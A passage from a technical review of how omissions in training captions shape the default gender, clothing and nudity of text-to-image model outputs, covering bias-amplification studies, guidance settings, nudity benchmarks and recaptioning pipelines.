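The best test of whether omissions in captions matter is a 2023 study of gender. Several researchers had already reported that image models exaggerated the stereotypes in their training data, which was puzzling because training rewards a model for matching the data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examined 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5.

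For each occupation they took a random sample of 500 LAION images whose captions named it. They also generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They kept images with one detectable face and used CLIP to classify the person as male or female, discarding uncertain cases. If T is the percentage of women in the training images and G the percentage in the generated ones, then

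amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

which is positive when the generated images are further from an even split. The average left out occupations that leaned towards women in one set and men in the other.

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images, an amplification of 15 points. But in the training images, women were 40% of the engineers whose captions stated a gender and only 10% of those whose captions didn't. The prompts didn't state a gender either, and the model reproduced the 10% share.

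These percentages imply that about half of the captions stated a gender, with rates of about 80% for female engineers and 40% for male ones. People seem to have mentioned gender more often when it was unexpected, just as they might mention a banana's color when it is green. Seshadri and colleagues directly report the rates for mechanics, with captions stating the gender of 68% of the women and 30% of the men.

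Assume, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 mechanics in the training images are women. The captions don't mention gender for 32% of the women, or 6.4, and for 70% of the 80 men, or 56. Women are therefore 6.4 of the 62.4 mechanics whose gender isn't mentioned, or about 10%. A model that reproduced this share exactly would appear to have halved the share of women.

Engineers are an unusually neat case. Across all the occupations, the average amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 depended on which training images the researchers used for comparison:

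| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions similar to the prompts that don't state gender | 4.35 |

Dropping the captions that state gender removes about a third of the apparent amplification, which is the part that explicit mentions can explain. The similarity search, which picked the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt, addresses other differences between captions and prompts. For example, captions containing "president" include the heads of business associations and a president of basketball operations, while the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" tends to produce a national leader. The share of women may differ between these two groups, whether or not the captions state gender.

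Later work doesn't always include the correction. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a 2026 survey, still gives the fall from 25% to 10% among engineers as its example of amplification.

### The amplification that remains

The remaining 4.35 points are an average over four quite different prompts. Amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". It was statistically compatible with zero for the face prompt and the one asking for a smiling person, but not for the other two. Seemingly neutral wording can matter a lot. For example, the model generated mostly male attorneys in portrait photos and mostly female attorneys when the prompt showed them "at work".

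Seshadri and colleagues then used the training captions themselves as prompts, which removed any difference in wording, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure is low because more than half of the captions stated a gender, which the model followed 98% of the time. For captions that didn't state a gender, amplification was 2.05 points. It had been 8.66 points when the four standard prompts were compared with those captions, so most of that amplification came from differences in wording between the prompts and the captions. The formula's weakest assumption is therefore that short prompts resemble captions that omit the attribute.

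Both results were still statistically different from zero, so the model did add some bias of its own. One possible cause is the frozen CLIP text encoder, which learned associations from data that OpenAI hasn't released. Another is that generators don't match their training data perfectly. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) reports shifts in attribute frequencies even in models that use neither prompts nor guidance. Random drift like that in the letter videos seems less likely, because it should push some occupations towards an even split and others away from it.

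The same correction could apply to a larger study. Girrbach and colleagues compared the share of women in LAION-400M images whose alt text named a social category, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", with the share in images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. Across more than two thousand categories, a linear fit explained about 63% of the variation in the generated images. They included every caption naming the category, whether or not it stated a gender, so some of the unexplained 37% could come from differences in how often captions state gender. Other researchers could check this with the gender labels, which Girrbach and colleagues share on request. A good fit also doesn't rule out amplification, since the data would still fall on a straight line if a model exaggerated every category in proportion.

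The formula should apply to gender and any other visible attribute that captions sometimes state, such as clothing. It also predicts that recaptioning the same images will change the default, and researchers have since looked for such shifts in gender.

### How guidance can sharpen a default

Everything so far assumes that the software samples from what the network learned. In practice it uses guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the noise estimates with and without the prompt. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) tested the effect in *How I Met Your Bias*, using small models trained on faces and on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. In one of the digit datasets, 90% of the images had the background colour assigned to their digit. With weak guidance and few generation steps, the assigned colour appeared less often in the generated images than in the training images.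 With strong guidance it appeared more often, even though the network was the same.

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, Roos and colleagues varied the number of sampling steps instead of the guidance strength. Most users treat this setting as a trade-off between speed and quality, but it also changed the gender balance in portraits of lawyers. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women ranged from about one in twenty to about one in eighty. Some of the amplification that Seshadri and colleagues couldn't explain may come from settings like this.

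Teotia and colleagues varied guidance in a full-sized text-to-image model. Raising the guidance scale from 2 to 7.5 lowered their score for default diversity from 0.839 to 0.802 and raised their score for drawing attributes named in the prompt from 0.261 to 0.315. Higher guidance therefore helps with weakly learned words but narrows the defaults, and a developer can't use it to adjust one without affecting the other.

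Roos and colleagues suggest that strong guidance pulls images towards the average for their class, which favours the majority. Based on the guidance formula, however, it should favour whatever is more common with the prompt than without it. Both explanations predict the same result in their datasets, so the experiments can't show which is right. The predictions could differ for nudity. Suppose that 3% of the images with beach captions that don't mention nudity show it, compared with 1% of all training images. Nudity is rare in both groups, so a pull towards the majority would make it rarer still. But it is three times as common with the beach captions, so a push away from the empty prompt could raise its share above 3%.

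## Nudity and clothing when the prompt does not mention them

Researchers have studied default nudity much less carefully than default gender. The best-known measurement comes from *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023), which is mainly about a guidance method for suppressing unwanted content. The measurement used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which learned from LAION's alt text. That model is now several generations old, so its nudity rates are weak evidence about current products, but they show what training on alt text can lead to.

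### The country-body experiment

Schramowski and colleagues filled the template "[country] body" with 50 countries and generated 100 images for each, using the same settings. They then ran a detector called NudeNet on the images, counting only exposed genitalia. The template doesn't mention nudity, but it draws attention to the body. They chose it because it is ambiguous: a web image search for such a phrase can return a country's flag or charts that compare average bodies using lightly dressed figures.

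They also looked for the same pattern in the training data. For each phrase, they found the 100 images in LAION-2B whose CLIP vectors were closest to the phrase's vector and counted how many showed explicit nudity.

| Images showing explicit nudity | Japan | Average over 50 countries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nearest images in LAION-2B | 90% | 22% |
| 100 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 | over 75% | 35% |

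Japan ranked highest for nudity in both the nearest images and the generated images. Indonesia, Thailand and India were also among the top five countries for nudity in the nearest images. In the generated images, nudity was more common for countries in Europe, Asia and Oceania than for those in Africa and the Americas. Schramowski and colleagues present the experiment as a test of how the model portrays Asian women, but they report the results by country, not by gender.

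### Omission or association

Omission or association could explain the nudity. With omission, the training set contains nude images whose captions don't mention nudity, so a prompt that doesn't mention it can also produce nude images. With association, a word in the prompt appeared mostly with nude images in training, so the model learned to generate nudity for that word, much as it learns to generate swimwear for "swimming lesson".

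The nearest-image figures suggest that Japan stands out because of association. In the formula for the default, the odds of nudity are the odds in the images multiplied by the rate at which captions omit nudity, divided by the rate at which they omit clothing. If only 22% of the images for Japan were nude, like the average, captions would have to omit nudity almost 11 times as often as clothing to produce a default of 75%. Even if captions never mentioned nudity, they would have to mention clothing for about 91% of the clothed people, which is implausible for alt text.

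If 90% of the training images are nude, the model's default can be nude even when captions mention nudity more often than clothing. For example, if captions mentioned nudity for two-thirds of the nude images and never mentioned clothing, 75% of the images whose captions mention neither would still be nude.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because the 100 nearest images are not a random sample of the images captioned with the phrase. The search used CLIP to select them by their appearance, regardless of their captions. CLIP may associate "japanese" with nude pictures, and the search would then return such pictures even if their captions never used the word. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also uses a CLIP text encoder to process prompts, so the same bias could affect both rows of the table.

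Association can explain why the rate of nudity differs between countries, but captions that omit nudity may still help explain why it appears without a request. If every nude image had a caption that mentioned the nudity, the formula would predict none from a prompt that didn't mention it, no matter how many nude images had "Japanese" in their captions.

Schramowski and colleagues don't clearly separate omission from association. They describe the country results as "Grounded in reporting bias", which sounds like omission, but they attribute the result for Japan to the large amount of such content in LAION-5B, which is association. They did not measure how often the captions of nude images mentioned nudity, so their study can't show how much omission contributed.

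The closest figure to a caption count is second-hand. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 Bloomberg report that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms. This suggests that some captions do state sexual content, but calculating how often captions mention it when the image shows it would require knowing how many of the images were explicit.

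Results from Stable Diffusion 2 don't show which explanation is right either. Its developers removed sexual images before training, and the average nudity rate for the country template fell from about 35% to 12%. Under both explanations, the rate should fall when there are fewer nude images to learn from. The second version also had a different text encoder, so the filter may not account for the whole drop.

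### Data that would separate them

A first step would be to apply the clothing audit to images whose LAION captions contain each country's name, found with a text search instead of CLIP. This would give each country's share of nude images and mention rates. Omission would better explain the gap if countries had similar shares of nude images but different mention rates, and association would be the better explanation if the mention rates were similar but the shares differed.

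An experiment could test cause and effect, with swimwear standing in for nudity so that nobody has to train on explicit images. Suppose that 90% of the people labelled as coming from country A wear swimwear, compared with 22% for country B, and that there are equally many images of each. Researchers could train the same small model on three sets of captions:

- **Captions that name only the country.** The model should produce swimwear about 90% of the time for A and 22% for B.
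- **The same captions, with "swimwear" added wherever it appears.** Prompts that name only the country should now produce little swimwear. Any gap that remains would be an association that complete captions don't remove.
- **Captions with the country names shuffled among the images.** Both countries should produce swimwear about 56% of the time, because the names no longer carry information about clothing.

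The second set matters most for recaptioning because it tests whether stating an attribute in the captions keeps the model from associating it with a country's name. Running the experiment with two different text encoders would also show how much of the association comes from the encoder.

### Sexual associations in CLIP

CLIP learned from scraped captions too, and it has sexual associations of its own. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues studied nine CLIP models in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models ... Exhibit Sexual Objectification Bias* (2022). In one test they compared 20 ordinary photographs of women in a profession with 20 of men in the same profession. They measured how close each photograph was to a set of sexual descriptions, A, and to a set of job descriptions, B:

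s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

Here w is the vector for a photograph, and the two means run over the descriptions a in A and b in B. The effect size d is the average of s for the women minus the average for the men, divided by the standard deviation of s across all 40 photographs. A positive d means the photographs of women were closer to the sexual descriptions, relative to the job descriptions, than those of men were. By convention, a d of 0.8 is a large effect.

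The effect was positive and statistically significant for business in eight of the nine models, for medicine in seven and for science in three. ViT-L/14, the model whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses, scored 0.68 for business, 1.11 for medicine and −0.07 for science.

The measure is relative, so a positive d doesn't prove that CLIP links professional women with sex. The photographs of women could be just as far from the sexual descriptions as the photographs of men, but further from the job descriptions. That would still be a bias, but it would give less reason to expect nudity. The test also uses CLIP's image encoder, which Stable Diffusion doesn't use.

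*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) inverts CLIP by altering an image until CLIP scores it as a match for a text, without using an image generator. Many of the resulting images of women contained bras and partial nudity. Some of the sexualisation in generated images could therefore come from CLIP. If a generator uses CLIP as a frozen encoder, training the generator on new captions wouldn't change CLIP.

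In another test, Wolfe and colleagues found that clothing can affect what a captioner mentions. They used standardised photographs of ten white women, each wearing either a black shirt or a black bra, with the same range of facial expressions. A captioner built on CLIP used emotion words less than half as often when the women wore bras. For angry women in bras, words for anger appeared less than once per 1,000 captions.

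Wolfe and colleagues interpret this as objectification, meaning that the model treats a woman as a body and ignores her feelings. Another possible explanation, based on Grice's maxims, is that people writing captions mention a bra because it is unusual in a photograph, and leave out the facial expression. The captioner would then learn to do the same. The photographs include no men, so the test can't show whether the captioner treats shirtless men the same way.

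### Prompts from real users

Few people would type the phrase "[Country] body". To test prompts that people had actually used, Schramowski and colleagues built a benchmark called Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P). They searched Lexica, a collection of images that people had made with Stable Diffusion, using 26 keywords covering seven categories, including sexual content, violence and hate. They collected up to 250 prompts per keyword and had 4,703 after removing duplicates.

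Lexica's search matches the keyword to the image rather than the prompt, so a prompt could enter the benchmark without containing anything explicit. The prompts average 20 tokens, and a standard text classifier rated only 1.5% of them as toxic. A prompt's toxicity was only weakly related to whether it produced inappropriate images, so blocking offensive words would miss most of the prompts that produce them.

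Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two detectors together flagged 39% of all images and 35% of those in the sexual category. One detector often flagged harmless images, and the researchers estimated the false positive rate at roughly 9%.

I2P shows that a prompt without offensive words can produce an offensive image, but it is weaker evidence of what models do by default. A low toxicity score doesn't establish that a prompt leaves nudity unspecified, since a polite description of a nude painting would also score low. The prompts were also chosen because they, or prompts like them, had already produced such images, so the 35% rate doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would get unrequested nudity. A better estimate would use only prompts that neither state nor imply anything about clothing.

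Rates from different tests are hard to compare even for a single model. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a baseline and reported 48.9% inappropriate images. Since the model is the same, the difference from 39% must come from the prompts, the detectors or how the images were generated.

### Women and men in newer models

Doh and colleagues made the clearest comparison of women and men on neutral prompts, testing Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. Their neutral prompts asked for a front photo of a person and gave only race and gender. For each combination, they generated 200 images per model, along with thousands more from prompts that added a trait such as intelligence or happiness. Both models showed women with more exposed skin than men, mainly on the neck, shoulders and chest, whatever trait the prompt named. An automatic detector also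 flagged images of women as unsafe for work more often than images of men.

The detector's results are weaker evidence than they seem. Doh and colleagues acknowledge that such detectors tend to rate women as more sexual than men in comparable images. The observation about skin came from looking through the images without counting garments. Low necklines are also common in ordinary women's clothing, so even a model that matched real photographs perfectly would show some difference.

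According to Doh and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1 relied on filtered LAION data, whereas the developers of version 3.5 used sexual-content filters and synthetic captions. Recaptioning and filtering together evidently didn't remove the difference between women and men. But the models also differ in design and size, and the training data for 3.5 is undisclosed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the captions.

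Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found a starker difference in models that people download and run themselves. They gave a one-word prompt for either a woman or a man to Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and the ten most popular full models on CivitAI, a site for sharing modified image generators. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Every model started from the same random noise, so the results illustrate the problem but don't provide a reliable rate for any model. Most of the ten were modified versions of the two Stable Diffusion models, so their defaults may reflect what hobbyists added as much as the original alt text.

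Human ratings avoid the detector's bias but still reflect the raters' own. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), 60 women and non-binary people in Britain judged 1,200 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a Freepik model trained on images labelled as safe. Three people rated each image from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work). About 22% of the ratings were 4 or higher, with no significant difference between the two models. Most of the prompts described a person's appearance, such as their hair or nose, so they were less neutral than those of Doh and colleagues.

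Dinkar and colleagues report that neutral descriptions of women received lower ratings than several other groups, which would count against a sexualised default for women. However, they may have read the result backwards. The function they used, from the statistics package statsmodels, subtracts the first group's average from the second's. Read that way, their table shows neutral descriptions of women scoring about 0.5 to 0.6 points higher than positive or negative descriptions of men and negative descriptions of women. The same correction would remove another odd result, that flattering descriptions of women produced uglier images. Until someone checks the original ratings, this comparison shouldn't count as evidence for or against a sexualised default.

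There seems to be no comparable measurement of clothing for the leading commercial models. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tests Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 on neutral prompts, but it measures gender and skin tone rather than clothing. A similar audit of clothing could use prompts that differ only in gender, generate hundreds of images from each, and have people record the garments and uncovered skin in each image, so that neither a detector nor a rater has to judge what looks sexual.

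## How recaptioning works and where captioners fail

If models draw unrequested nudity partly because captions leave clothing out, developers can try training on fuller captions. Paying people to describe billions of images would cost too much, so developers use a captioner. A typical pipeline has five steps:

1. Choose an existing captioner or train a new one.
2. Fine-tune it on good captions, or write an instruction, to get the wanted level of detail.
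3. Run it over every image in the training set.
4. Decide how often training will use the new captions and how often the originals.
5. Train the image generator.

### DALL-E 3's captioner

Betker and colleagues built DALL-E 3's captioner from a language model, which predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. To make it describe pictures, they also gave it CLIP's encoding of the image. In slightly simplified form, training maximised

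L(t, i) = Σ_j log P(t_j | t_{j−k}, …, t_{j−1}; F(i); Θ)

Here i is an image, t is its caption and t_j is the caption's j-th token. k is the number of previous tokens the model can use, F(i) is CLIP's encoding of the image, and Θ is the captioner's weights. The sum is large when the captioner assigns a high probability to the captions already in the dataset.

The first version was a good captioner but showed "a reluctance to describe details". It learned this fault from its training captions, because the objective rewards a captioner for writing what people wrote about similar images. If people mention a coat in 2% of the pictures that show one, a captioner that matches them perfectly will also mention it 2% of the time. Always choosing the most likely next token, a common way to generate captions, could push that rate close to zero.

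Betker and colleagues then fine-tuned two separate versions of this base captioner. They trained one on a small set of captions that described only the main subject, and it produced what they call short synthetic captions. They trained the other on long captions that also covered the surroundings, visible text, style and colours, and it produced descriptive synthetic captions. For the bathtub image whose alt text was a plumbing advertisement, the short caption was "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor." The descriptive caption had five sentences and mentioned three pendant lights, a window and a potted plant.

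Synthetic captions have regularities that a generator can come to depend on. If every training caption ended with a full stop, for example, prompts without one might work less well. Betker and colleagues therefore mixed in original captions. Each time an image came up in training, they used its synthetic caption with 95% probability and its original caption with 5%.

Those few originals could strongly affect defaults. If the synthetic captions always stated what people were wearing, every caption that didn't mention clothing would be an original. By the formula for the default, a prompt that didn't mention clothing would then produce the same mixture as before recaptioning. The real effect is probably weaker, because the model would rarely see such captions, but a developer who wants to change a default should check the remaining originals too.

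### Ways to get more detail

Fine-tuning a captioner can take very few examples. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (Segalis, Valevski and colleagues, 2023) describes RECAP, a method that used PaLI, a Google captioning model, fine-tuned on 100 images. People wrote a short caption and a detailed one for each image, keeping the detailed one to at most two sentences so that it would fit Stable Diffusion's text encoder. A fixed prefix determined whether the captioner produced a short or a detailed caption.

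The researchers ran the captioner on 10 million LAION photographs. Its long captions averaged 21 words and its short ones 6, compared with 11 for the alt text. On a scale of 1 to 5 for faithfulness and completeness, human raters gave the alt text 2.9, the short captions 3.6 and the long captions 4.3.

Newer captioners can follow written instructions. In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) built a captioner from the LLaVA-1.5 design and Meta's LLaMA-3 language model, and prompted it to "be as descriptive as possible". They ran it on about 1.3 billion images to make Recap-DataComp-1B. The new captions, limited to 128 tokens, averaged almost five times the length of the originals. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, rated their fluency and accuracy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for the originals.

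On LongCLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts, Li and colleagues also report a score of 89.91 for the new captions and 10.09 for the originals, which they describe as a nearly ninefold improvement. But the two scores add up to exactly 100, as do their ordinary CLIP scores, 49.57 and 50.43. The scores look like shares from a direct comparison, so they probably show which caption matched better, not that one matched nine times as well.

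An instruction can also specify the form of the caption. For Re-LAION-Caption 19M, Merchant and colleagues asked for four sentences covering the subjects and their actions, the setting, the aesthetics, and the camera's perspective. When they combined the last two, the captioner tended to ignore one of them. The instruction doesn't mention clothing, so a captioner could follow it and still leave clothing out. A script checked that each caption had the right format. Merchant and colleagues reran the captioner on 17,320 defective cases, but this fixed only 122, and they discarded the other 17,198 images.

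### Keeping the alt text

A captioner that sees only the image often can't know a place's name or an animal's species. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Altogether*, also give their captioner the alt text. Its training objective adds the earlier caption, t′, to the information available for predicting each token:

L(t, t′, i) = Σ_j log P(t_j | t_{j−k}, …, t_{j−1}; t′; F(i); Θ)

Annotators created training examples by correcting and expanding the alt text of about 23,000 images. Two companies did the work, then swapped images and revised each other's captions. One alt text, "common iguana, 06/01/2004", became a description of an iguana with a grey head and green body climbing on a branch. The average caption length rose from 13 words to 82 after the first revision and 83 after the second. During training, the software sometimes left the alt text blank so that the captioner would also work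 without it.

### Several captions for each image

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) captioned the training images for i1, an open text-to-image model from June 2026, using Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that reads images and text. They asked it for a detailed one-paragraph description of each image. They generated five captions per image for eight datasets, but only two per image for the largest dataset and one per image for the remaining two, because their computing resources were limited.

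More captions per picture can help the generator learn words without changing what it generates by default. Suppose a captioner mentions swimwear in 60% of its captions for pictures that show it. If each picture gets five independent captions, about 99% of the pictures will have at least one that mentions swimwear. But training uses only one caption at a time, and 40% of the captions used still omit swimwear.

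For the MONET dataset, released in May 2026, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) reduced 2.9 billion image-text pairs to 103.8 million and captioned the images with four models. Florence-2-Large writes short captions, while ShareGPT4V-7B, InternVL3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write long ones.

| Dataset or method | Images | What the captioner receives | Captions per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | 10 million | Image and a prefix for length | One short, one long |
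| Recap-DataComp-1B | 1.3 billion | Image and a general instruction | One |
| Altogether | 5 billion | Image and alt text | One |
| Re-LAION-Caption 19M | 19 million | Image and a four-part instruction | One |
| i1 | 163 million | Image and a general instruction | One to five |
| MONET | 104 million | Image and, for three models, a general instruction | Four |

Building MONET took about 175,000 GPU-hours, and recaptioning used 79% of them, or almost five seconds per image. Xu and colleagues' captioner, which has a much smaller language model, takes 740 days to caption a billion images on one Nvidia A100 GPU, or 0.06 seconds per image. They estimate that a captioner with a 13-billion-parameter language model would take 4,452 days. The projects used different hardware, so the comparison is rough, but using larger captioners or running several can take many times more GPU time.

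### Invented details and lost names

Captioners invent details. When DALL-E 3's captioner described botanical drawings, it often made up the plant's genus and species, even when the correct names were written on the drawing. It also invented bird species or left them out. As a result, DALL-E 3 was unreliable at drawing specific species. The model also struggled with phrases like "to the left of", a problem that Betker and colleagues trace to the captioner's mistakes about position.

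Fine-tuning may encourage a captioner to invent details. In one of Segalis and colleagues' examples, the alt text names a Ducati motorcycle. The original PaLI model's caption, "a motorcycle with a black background", gave no make, but the fine-tuned version wrote "A green benelli motorcycle", naming a different manufacturer. One of the human-written captions in their paper identifies a car as a Willys. Such examples could train a captioner to name makes without training it to recognise them.

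A vaguer caption avoids this mistake but loses information. In Recap-DataComp-1B, the new caption for a picture labelled "Western Kingbird" is "A small, gray and yellow bird", and the one for a train in Moyie, British Columbia, is "A yellow train". Both captions may be accurate, but a generator trained only on captions like these can't learn what a kingbird is.

Giving the captioner the alt text helps it get names right. Without it, Xu and colleagues' captioner called a great gray owl a "Northern Saw-whet Owl" and gave it a made-up Latin name. With the correct name in the alt text, the caption was right. When the alt text was "a bird and a dog", the captioner correctly left out the dog but again named the wrong owl.

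However, the captioner doesn't always reject false alt text. Xu and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well its captions matched 500 images. The average score was 33.3 when the captioner was given each image's own alt text and 32.4 when it was given none. When it was given alt text from randomly chosen images, the score fell to 29.4, about the same as the original alt text scored by itself. This matters for web data because some alt text has nothing to do with its image.

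### Habits that spread through a dataset

An accurate caption can still be unlike anything a user would type. Aubin and colleagues print Florence's captions for six images, and all six begin with "The image shows". One example caption from Recap-DataComp-1B begins with "The first image shows", although there is only one image. Li and colleagues trained their captioner partly on data made for image editing, so the captioner may have learned the phrase from comparisons of two pictures.

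MONET uses four captioners to reduce the effect of any one model's habits, but different captioners can share habits. For a photograph of a family with a baby, both ShareGPT4V and InternVL3 used the phrase "creating a warm and intimate atmosphere". Xu and colleagues instruct annotators to remove comments about mood and to start captions with phrases like "a photo of". These openings are also a habit, but people do write prompts that way.

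When a captioner regularly leaves something out, the omission is harder to notice than a stock phrase and could do more damage. People who write alt text differ in what they leave out, so some of it will mention clothing even if most doesn't. If a single captioner consistently avoids a subject, that subject can disappear from every caption in the dataset. Using several captioners helps only if they don't all avoid it. Zeng and colleagues found that the choice of captioner substantially affected the finished generator, though they measured how well it followed prompts, not its defaults.

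### Guesses about people

The captions of that family photograph also show how captioners guess. The alt text was "A baby nurses while dad and brother look on." Florence described a man and a woman with a newborn and said the woman was "likely his wife" because both were looking lovingly at the baby, which doesn't show that they are married. Gemini described two parents and an older brother, while InternVL3 counted only three people, including the baby, so at least one of these two captions is wrong.

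If a captioner guesses gender from clothing and calls everyone in a dress a woman, its captions will link women with dresses more strongly than the photographs do. A text-to-image model trained on those captions would learn the stronger link.

Xu and colleagues told their annotators not to add names or state anyone's racial or ethnic origin, skin colour, hair colour, religion or facial expression. Gender and clothing are not on the list, but a cautious annotator might still leave out a headscarf because it is possible evidence of religion. Clear guidelines would specify whether to describe the garment without naming a religion.

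In a separate audit of about 5 million MONET images, Aubin and colleagues required their labelling model to identify visual evidence before choosing a gender, age group, skin tone or cultural origin, and to answer "unknown" if the evidence was insufficient. Captioning instructions could include the same rule, using "a person" when gender is unclear.

### Measuring what a caption leaves out

To find omissions, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *RICO*, redraw an image from its caption and compare the result with the original. Each round updates the caption as follows:

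c_i = R(T(c_{i−1}), v_0, c_{i−1})

Here v_0 is the original image and c_{i−1} is the current caption. T is the image generator FLUX.1-dev, which draws a picture from that caption. R is GPT-4o, which compares this picture with the original and revises the caption to correct errors and add missing details. For example, if a caption mentions a car but not its colour, the generator might draw a blue car where the original is red, and GPT-4o can then add the colour.

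The researchers measured the improvement with CapsBench, a question-and-answer test of how accurate and complete a caption is. Captions from Qwen2-VL scored 42.0% before revision and 59.0% after two rounds. For LLaVA-1.5, the score rose from 29.5% to 53.1%. Redrawing every image takes a lot of compute, so they also trained a version of Qwen2-VL, called RICO-Flash, to prefer the revised captions. It scored 55.3% without redrawing any images.

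Redrawing, like the people who write web captions, is better at picking up unusual details than ordinary ones. If a caption leaves out an office worker's shirt and trousers, the generator will probably draw them anyway. The two pictures will then match, and nothing will prompt GPT-4o to add the clothes.

Asking questions about the caption avoids this because the answers don't depend on what a generator draws. A clothing test could include questions about what each person is wearing on their upper and lower body and whether their chest, buttocks or genitals are uncovered. A person or a model would answer from the caption alone, with "not stated" as an option, and someone who has seen the image would check the answers. Counting "not stated" separately from wrong answers would show which details were omitted and which were invented.

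### Whether captioners mention clothing

Captioners sometimes mention clothing without being asked. Three of the four MONET captions for the family photograph describe what someone is wearing, although none of the instructions mentioned clothes. Gemini's caption is the most thorough and mentions the boy's blue T-shirt, the father's striped one and the mother's black top.

Other long captions leave clothing out. Li and colleagues show a caption for a crowded Florida beach that describes the umbrellas, the sun loungers, the colour of the water and the sky, but not what anyone is wearing. Segalis and colleagues' long caption for a girl drawing a skeleton mentions that she is kneeling and that the skeleton is cardboard, but not what she is wearing. These are selected examples, so they can't show how often captions mention clothing. They show that a caption can be several times longer than the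 alt text and still omit clothing, leaving the generator to learn it from the image alone.

The family photograph is also the closest these examples come to nudity. According to the alt text, the baby is nursing, but none of the four captions mentions it. The captioners may have avoided the subject, or they may not have recognised it, since Florence's caption mentions a cloth and Gemini's describes shadow. One photograph isn't enough to tell which. A captioner that also received the alt text, like Xu and colleagues', would at least have had the word "nurses" in its input.

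These datasets are a poor place to look for refusals because their makers usually remove sexual images before captioning. Aubin and colleagues ran three nudity detectors and discarded the about 1.2 million images that at least one of them flagged. Near the cut-off, one detector mainly caught harmless or mildly unsafe pictures, often sculptures and paintings. Segalis and colleagues kept only photographs that LAION's classifier rated as unlikely to be unsafe, and Merchant and colleagues started from a safety-filtered version of LAION.

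### What refusals and euphemisms would do

Companies train many general-purpose models to decline some sexual requests. A captioner based on such a model might refuse to describe a nude picture or soften the description to something like "a woman reclines in warm light". The effect on the image generator would depend on how the pipeline handles the refusal or the softened caption.

Take the earlier invented example of 100 nude and 900 clothed images, and suppose that the captioner mentions clothing for 80% of the clothed people. The default then depends on how it handles the nude images:

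| Captions of the nude images | Nude images with silent captions | Clothed images with silent captions | Default share of nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captioner states the nudity for 90% | 10 | 180 | 5% |
| The captioner states it for 10% and uses euphemisms for the rest | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| The captioner refuses, and the pipeline discards the images | 0 | 180 | 0% |
| The captioner refuses, and the pipeline uses alt text that states the nudity for 10% | 90 | 180 | 33% |

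Euphemisms are the most worrying case because nothing in the pipeline would flag a caption that is fluent and fits the picture but doesn't mention the nudity. Refusals are easier to find. Merchant and colleagues' format check would probably have caught them, and discarding the image would have the same effect as filtering it out. If nobody checks, the refusal becomes the caption. Few users write prompts that resemble refusals, so this might not change the generator's default output much, but the generator would never learn the words for what the picture shows.

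### An instruction that requires state of dress

To make captions reliable about clothing, a developer could add something like this to the captioning instruction:

> For each person, name the visible clothes and their colours. Then choose one: dressed, swimwear, underwear, bare-chested, partly nude, fully nude, or cannot tell. Do this even when the clothing is ordinary. If someone is partly or fully nude, name the uncovered parts of the body in plain words. Use the same terms for women and men. Do not guess about anything hidden or outside the picture. Put this information near the beginning.

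The instruction requires captioners to describe ordinary clothing because they, like people, may otherwise mention only what is unusual. It also requires them to name uncovered body parts in plain words, to discourage euphemisms. Captioners can write "cannot tell" instead of guessing that someone photographed from the waist up is wearing trousers. This information goes early in the caption so that it is kept when a text encoder cuts off a long caption.

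The fixed list of categories lets a script reject captions that omit the answer. The final captions should still vary their wording, since users might write "shirtless", "topless" or "naked". If the dataset also has short captions, they should include the answer too, because they most resemble the prompts people type.

Instructions alone won't be enough. When Kamath and colleagues explicitly asked people for negations, almost half of the captions had none. A captioner might also refuse, in which case the developer could fine-tune an open model on human-written examples, as Segalis and colleagues did. They suggest clothing as a possible use of their method. A hundred images would probably be too few to cover every category for both women and men. Any nude images collected for this purpose would also need screening for child sexual abuse material before annotators or captioners saw them.

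Before recaptioning the whole dataset, the developer should check a sample of the new captions by running the clothing audit proposed for alt text and counting refusals and euphemisms.

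## What dense captions change

Developers adopted recaptioning mainly to make models follow detailed prompts, and it helps. It also changes what a model draws from a short prompt, which matters more for unrequested nudity.

### Following detailed prompts

In the best-known early test, from 2023, Betker and colleagues trained three image models that differed only in their training captions, using about a billion image samples for each. One model used only the original web captions, one used 95% short synthetic captions, and one used 95% descriptive synthetic captions. They then generated 50,000 images from each model and used CLIP to measure how well the images matched their prompts. Both models trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the web-caption model when the prompts were original captions, and much higher when the prompts were long synthetic ones.

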